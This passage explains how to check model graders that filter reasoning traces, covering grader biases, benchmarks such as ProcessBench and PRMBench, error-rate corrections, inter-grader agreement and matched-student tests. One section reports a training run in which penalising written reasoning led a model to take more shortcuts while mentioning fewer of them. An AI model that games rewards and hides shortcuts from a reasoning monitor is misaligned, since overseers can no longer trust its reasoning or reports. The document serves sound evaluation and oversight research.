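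The search found 48 biases in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 in one with 7 billion and 19 in one with 14 billion. Larger models seem to have fewer biases, although these counts are generous because they include any bias that raised the error rate at all. One bias is a preference for text that exactly matches a reference, even when another answer is equally good. This could mislead anyone who grades traces against a teacher's solution. Across seven graders, the altered responses raised the error rate by 6.9 points on average and by 11.1 points in mathematics, where the graders initially made the fewest errors.

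Lai and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from such responses, and four of five powerful models did no better on it than guessing. Graders should do better on ordinary training data, which is not designed to mislead. Still, the result shows that removing the well-known biases leaves many others.

### Why faithfulness is the hardest property to grade

Most of these faults should shrink as graders improve, but no grader can always judge faithfulness from the text alone. Suppose ten identical traces calculate 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. In six of them the model really did the calculation, and in the other four it copied 408 from a note in the prompt. A grader that sees only the traces has to give them all the same verdict, so it can be right about at most six. The text is enough to judge step validity, though, because anyone can check that 17 × 4 is 68.

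Longer traces often contain clues that the reasoning is unfaithful, such as a conclusion that nothing in the trace supports. But these clues show only that the justification is bad, and a model can avoid leaving them by writing a better one. Selecting traces for apparent faithfulness could therefore favour the most convincing rationalisations.

Nobody can observe everything that determined a grader's verdict, so Tapwal and colleagues studied graders' explanations by changing a label and recording whether the verdict and explanation changed with it. The hint test addresses the same problem in reasoning traces in the same way, and the grader only has to check whether the trace mentions the hint.

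### When a grade becomes a training target

A grader's faults do more damage once a model trains on its verdicts, because the model can learn to exploit them. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that the company had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took but failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

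If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. The openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an improvement.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which reinforcement learning can produce without any pressure on the reasoning.

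Filtering traces with a grader can have a similar effect without any reinforcement learning. Suppose 100 traces take a shortcut and 11 of them never mention it. A grader that rejects every trace that mentions its shortcut removes 89 and keeps the 11 whose shortcuts a reader cannot detect, so the student model sees only unmentioned shortcuts. Google responded by choosing not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer who selects training data can instead look for shortcuts in the solutions, for instance by running each program on tests hidden from the model that wrote it, and discard the traces whose solutions fail, whether or not they mention a shortcut.

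## How to check a grader before relying on its scores

A developer can find many of a grader's faults before using it to select training data. The table lists five checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort, with the strongest claim each supports.

| Check | Claim it supports | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the grader on a public benchmark with known errors | It finds errors of this kind in text of this kind | A few thousand model calls |
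| Compare two graders | The verdicts do not depend on which of the two gives them | A second set of model calls |
| Grade pairs of traces that differ in one respect | This difference changes the grader's verdicts | Two grades per pair, plus the work of making the pairs |
| Have people label a random sample without seeing the grades | About this share of the kept traces is flawed | Tens to hundreds of hours of expert time |
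| Train matched students on high-scored, low-scored and random traces | The scores predict what this student learns, on this test | At least nine training runs |

### Benchmarks with known errors

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to math problems from school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution, using a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts out of at most five agreed, which removed about 30%. The benchmark's solutions are probably easier to grade than ordinary traces because the most disputed cases are missing.

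A grader has to identify the first wrong step in a solution or find that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies that exact step and the share of sound solutions it passes. One small Qwen model passed every sound school-level solution but located only 15.5% of the errors. Its F1 was 27, while an ordinary average would have been 58.

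The table gives both figures for the easiest subset and for one of the two olympiad subsets, and the average F1 over all four. The first four rows are historical results from December 2024. The last row gives the scores of a step grader that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues trained and reported in *GPRM* (November 2026).

| Grader | School: errors located | School: sound passed | Olympiad: errors located | Olympiad: sound passed | Average F1 |
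|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | 32.4 | 91.7 | 15.0 | 71.1 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.8 | 96.9 | 38.7 | 92.6 | 61.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 | 95.3 | 61.4 | 54.6 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 97.9 | 80.2 | 95.6 | 87.9 |
| GPRM (14B) | 62.3 | 93.4 | 70.8 | 77.4 | 75.8 |

The specialised 2026 grader still scores below o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested a current general model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 solutions from the two easier subsets, with reference solutions in its prompt. It identified the exact first wrong step in 85% of flawed solutions and passed 97% of sound ones. o1-mini scored about the same without references. Claude Opus 5.5 was at most one step away in 94% of flawed solutions, so disputes over which of two neighbouring steps went wrong first may explain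 much of the remaining gap.

ProcessBench provides less evidence about long traces, because even in its olympiad subsets, fewer than one solution in ten has 15 or more steps. *Hard2Verify* (2025) covers longer solutions by stronger models, but labelling them took over 500 hours. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) counts 200 solutions in that benchmark, which works out to about two and a half hours each.

To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o alter correct solutions to introduce particular types of error, such as a missing condition, a contradiction or circular reasoning. The benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and found that over 92% of the changes were correct. The score combines performance on sound and wrong steps, and random guessing scores 50. In early 2025, the best model scored 68.8 and people scored 83.8. A grader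 from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues reached 74.6 in November 2026.

A grader that approves almost everything can still get a middling score. ReasonEval-7B scored 60 on PRMBench while accepting 95.5% of sound steps and catching only 21.2% of wrong ones. A developer should therefore check these two rates separately. Ling and colleagues tested three inexpensive models from 2026 on 600 PRMBench items. The models labelled 70% to 82% of steps correctly but found the first error only 58% to 64% of the time.

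*ReTraceQA* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested graders outside mathematics. Seven small models answered commonsense questions, and three of the researchers labelled the first error, if any, in 2,421 traces. Graders trained on mathematics did badly. The best of them averaged an F1 of 40.7, and Math-Shepherd located only 4.2% of the errors in one subset. O1-mini, the strongest grader tested, scored 62.3 without access to the right answers and 74.4 with it. All these graders date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are out of date too.

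A filter only has to detect that a trace is flawed, so the share of errors a grader locates exactly understates how many flawed traces it would catch. Molfese and colleagues also report how many flawed traces were flagged at all. With the correct answers in its prompt, o1-mini flagged 89.8% of them, but checking the final answers alone flagged 69.2%, because many flawed traces also had wrong answers. For a developer who has already filtered by answer, the relevant figure is the share of the remaining flawed traces that o1-mini caught. If it caught all the flawed traces with wrong answers, that share is about two thirds (20.6 of 30.8 percentage points).

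### What an error rate does to a filter

Suppose 1,000 traces have passed an answer filter and 260 of them are flawed, about the share Ye and colleagues found. Suppose also that a grader flags 70% of the flawed traces and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 182 | 78 | 260 |
| Sound | 74 | 666 | 740 |
| Total | 256 | 744 | 1,000 |

Filtering lowers the share of flawed traces from 26% to 10.5% (78 of the 744 kept), but it also discards 74 sound ones. Running the same grader again would help little, since it would probably miss the same 78 flawed traces.

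The grader flags 256 traces, almost exactly the true number of flawed ones, but only because its 78 misses and 74 false alarms nearly cancel. In general, the flagged share has to be corrected. Let θ be the true flawed share, $q_1$ the share of flawed traces the grader catches, and $q_0$ the share of sound traces it passes. The flagged share *p* consists of correct catches and false alarms:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

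Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.256 + 0.9 - 1}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.26$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders. The correction recovers the number of flawed traces but cannot identify the 78 that the grader missed.

The correction works only if the grader's error rates are the same on the new traces as on the labelled traces used to measure them. Those rates can change a great deal. In the ProcessBench table, QwQ wrongly found errors in 4.7% of sound school-level solutions but 45.4% of sound olympiad-level ones.

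Suppose the grader in the example moves to harder problems, where it catches only 50% of flawed traces and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones. If 26% of traces are still flawed, it flags 130 + 222 = 352 in 1,000. A developer who applies the old rates would estimate the flawed share as (0.352 − 0.1) / 0.6, or 42%. If the grader instead becomes lenient, catching 40% of flawed traces and wrongly flagging 5% of sound ones, it flags 141 and the same calculation gives 7%. The developer can't detect either error from the flagged share alone.

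A weak grader's scores are hard to correct even when its rates are stable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a denominator of 0.6, an error of one point in the flagged share becomes an error of 1.7 points in the estimate. With a denominator of 0.1, it becomes ten points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a grader of customer-service-style transactions flagged nothing in one data set, so there was no signal to correct. The paper also warns against mixing levels, such as using a catch rate for single steps to correct a count of whole traces.

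The labelled sample also adds uncertainty. If a developer labels 100 right-answer traces and 26 are flawed, the catch rate is measured on only those 26, and if it comes out at 70%, the true rate could easily be 52% or 88%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points, and accounted for this uncertainty by resampling the grader's measured rates along with the data. Its estimates still depend on the assumption that rates measured on 164 labelled pairs of comments held for all 65,704 pairs.

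### Agreement between graders

A second grader is cheaper than a human sample, and the usual measure of agreement between two graders is Cohen's kappa. Suppose two graders each flag 20 of 100 traces, and 10 of the flagged traces are the same. They agree on those 10 and on the 70 that both pass, so their raw agreement is 80%. Two graders that each flagged 20% at random would also agree often, on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of traces. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve:

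$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

A high kappa does not show that either grader is right. Suppose two graders from related models both catch the same 182 flawed traces in the example, miss the same 78 and raise the same false alarms. Their kappa is 1, but the second grader adds no information. If their errors were independent, discarding every trace that either grader flagged would let only about 23 flawed traces (30% of 30%) get past both, though it would also remove about 141 sound traces instead of 74.

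*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that graders give inflated scores to models that share their mistakes, especially models from the same provider. Developers often respond by pairing graders from different companies, as *AudioProcessBench* (2026) does with Gemini and Qwen models.

This helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured ten graders on 1,133 pairs of responses and found an average correlation of 0.206 between their errors. The number of independent graders that would provide the same evidence is

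$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

Two graders that differed only in the random seed used to train them had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model therefore reduces shared errors but doesn't remove them. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 graders disagreed with the human label on the same 38 items of one test. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Some of those items may be hard, and some of the human labels may be wrong.

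### Pairs that differ in one respect

A developer can reveal a fault that all the graders share by changing one feature of a text, as Soumik did with formatting, and having each version graded separately. The grade should fall if the change inserts a real error, but stay the same if it only adds headings or rewords a sentence.

The traces whose verdicts change are the informative ones. Suppose a developer adds headings to 200 traces, and 30 go from fail to pass while 10 go from pass to fail. If headings made no difference, about 20 of the 40 changes would go each way, give or take three. The split of 30 to 10 is therefore good evidence that the grader favours headings, even though 160 verdicts stayed the same.

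Ling and colleagues used this design to test whether knowing the right answer affects how a model grades steps. Four models graded the same PRMBench items with and without the answer in the prompt, across three groups of errors. Eleven of the 12 comparisons showed no significant difference, and the difference in the twelfth was tiny. This is some evidence that seeing the right answer doesn't make a grader more lenient, although PRMBench's inserted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. Golovneva and colleagues' automatic scores, for example, tracked deliberately inserted errors better than they tracked experts' judgements.

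### Blind human samples

The most direct way to find out how many flawed traces remain after filtering is to have people read a random sample of the traces that were kept. The readers should not see the grades, the teacher's name or each other's labels. If they find 21 flawed traces in a sample of 200 from a large filtered set, the flawed share is about 10.5%, with a margin of roughly four percentage points either way. This estimate does not depend on the grader's error rates, so it avoids the correction's main weakness. Reading a second random sample, taken from the discarded traces, gives an estimate of how many sound ones the filter removed.

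The sample used to check a grader must come from the kind of trace that the developer will filter. Theron judged 30 traces without seeing Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts and agreed with Claude on the exact step of the error in 28, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from 79% to 98%. But all 30 traces had wrong answers. The human check did not cover the 231 traces with right answers in which Claude also found errors, and a filter based on answers would let those traces through.

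People also disagree, especially about where an error begins. In a pilot with 18 physics and mathematics traces, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step it occurred in. A developer who only wants to discard flawed traces should therefore ask annotators to judge the trace as a whole, and use the error locations they mark to help resolve disputes. At 15 minutes per trace, two annotators need a combined 100 hours to check 200 traces. At the rate in *Hard2Verify*, a single annotator would need 500 hours to check them once.

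### Matched students

Even a grader that finds errors accurately may not choose useful training data. On questions about tables, Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025), in *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, found that a grader with 7 billion parameters judged steps at least as accurately as one with 32 billion on three of four data sets, yet was worse at picking right answers. Song and colleagues found almost no relation (−0.05) between seven graders' PRMBench scores and their success at choosing the best of eight answers, although the graders' success varied by less than three points, which left little to predict. Choosing training data is another task again, so it needs its own test:

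1. Have one teacher write many traces for each problem, and keep those with right answers.
2. For each problem, find traces whose lengths differ by less than 10%. From these, take the one with the highest score, the one with the lowest and one at random. Drop the problem if its traces are too few or their scores too similar.
3. Train copies of one student on each of the three sets with the same settings. Repeat this three times with different random seeds.
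4. Test all nine students on the same new problems, using an answer key.

All three sets then cover the same problems with nearly the same amount of text from the same teacher, as in the experiments that train matched students on different teachers' traces. If the students' reasoning also matters to the project, people or an unrelated grader should score it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a final evaluation is circular if its grader comes from the same family as the one that guided the training.

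The developer can decide how to use the scores by comparing the other results with those from the random set. If the students average 58% after training on high-scored traces, 51% after random ones and 44% after low-scored ones, the developer can select the highest-scored traces. If the results are 51%, 51% and 44%, the grader recognises bad traces but not especially good ones, so the developer should use it only to discard the worst. If low-scored traces produce the best student, the grader may be rewarding the kind of polish that made GPT-5.2's rewritten solutions less useful in Qian and colleagues' experiment.

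With 500 test problems and scores near 50%, the difference between two students has a standard error of about three points, so a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. The result also applies only to that student, teacher and subject. Longer traces sometimes teach more, so a grader may be useful because it prefers them, and matching the lengths excludes that benefit from the comparison. A fourth set, chosen by score alone from the same problems, would show how much of the grader's benefit comes from length.
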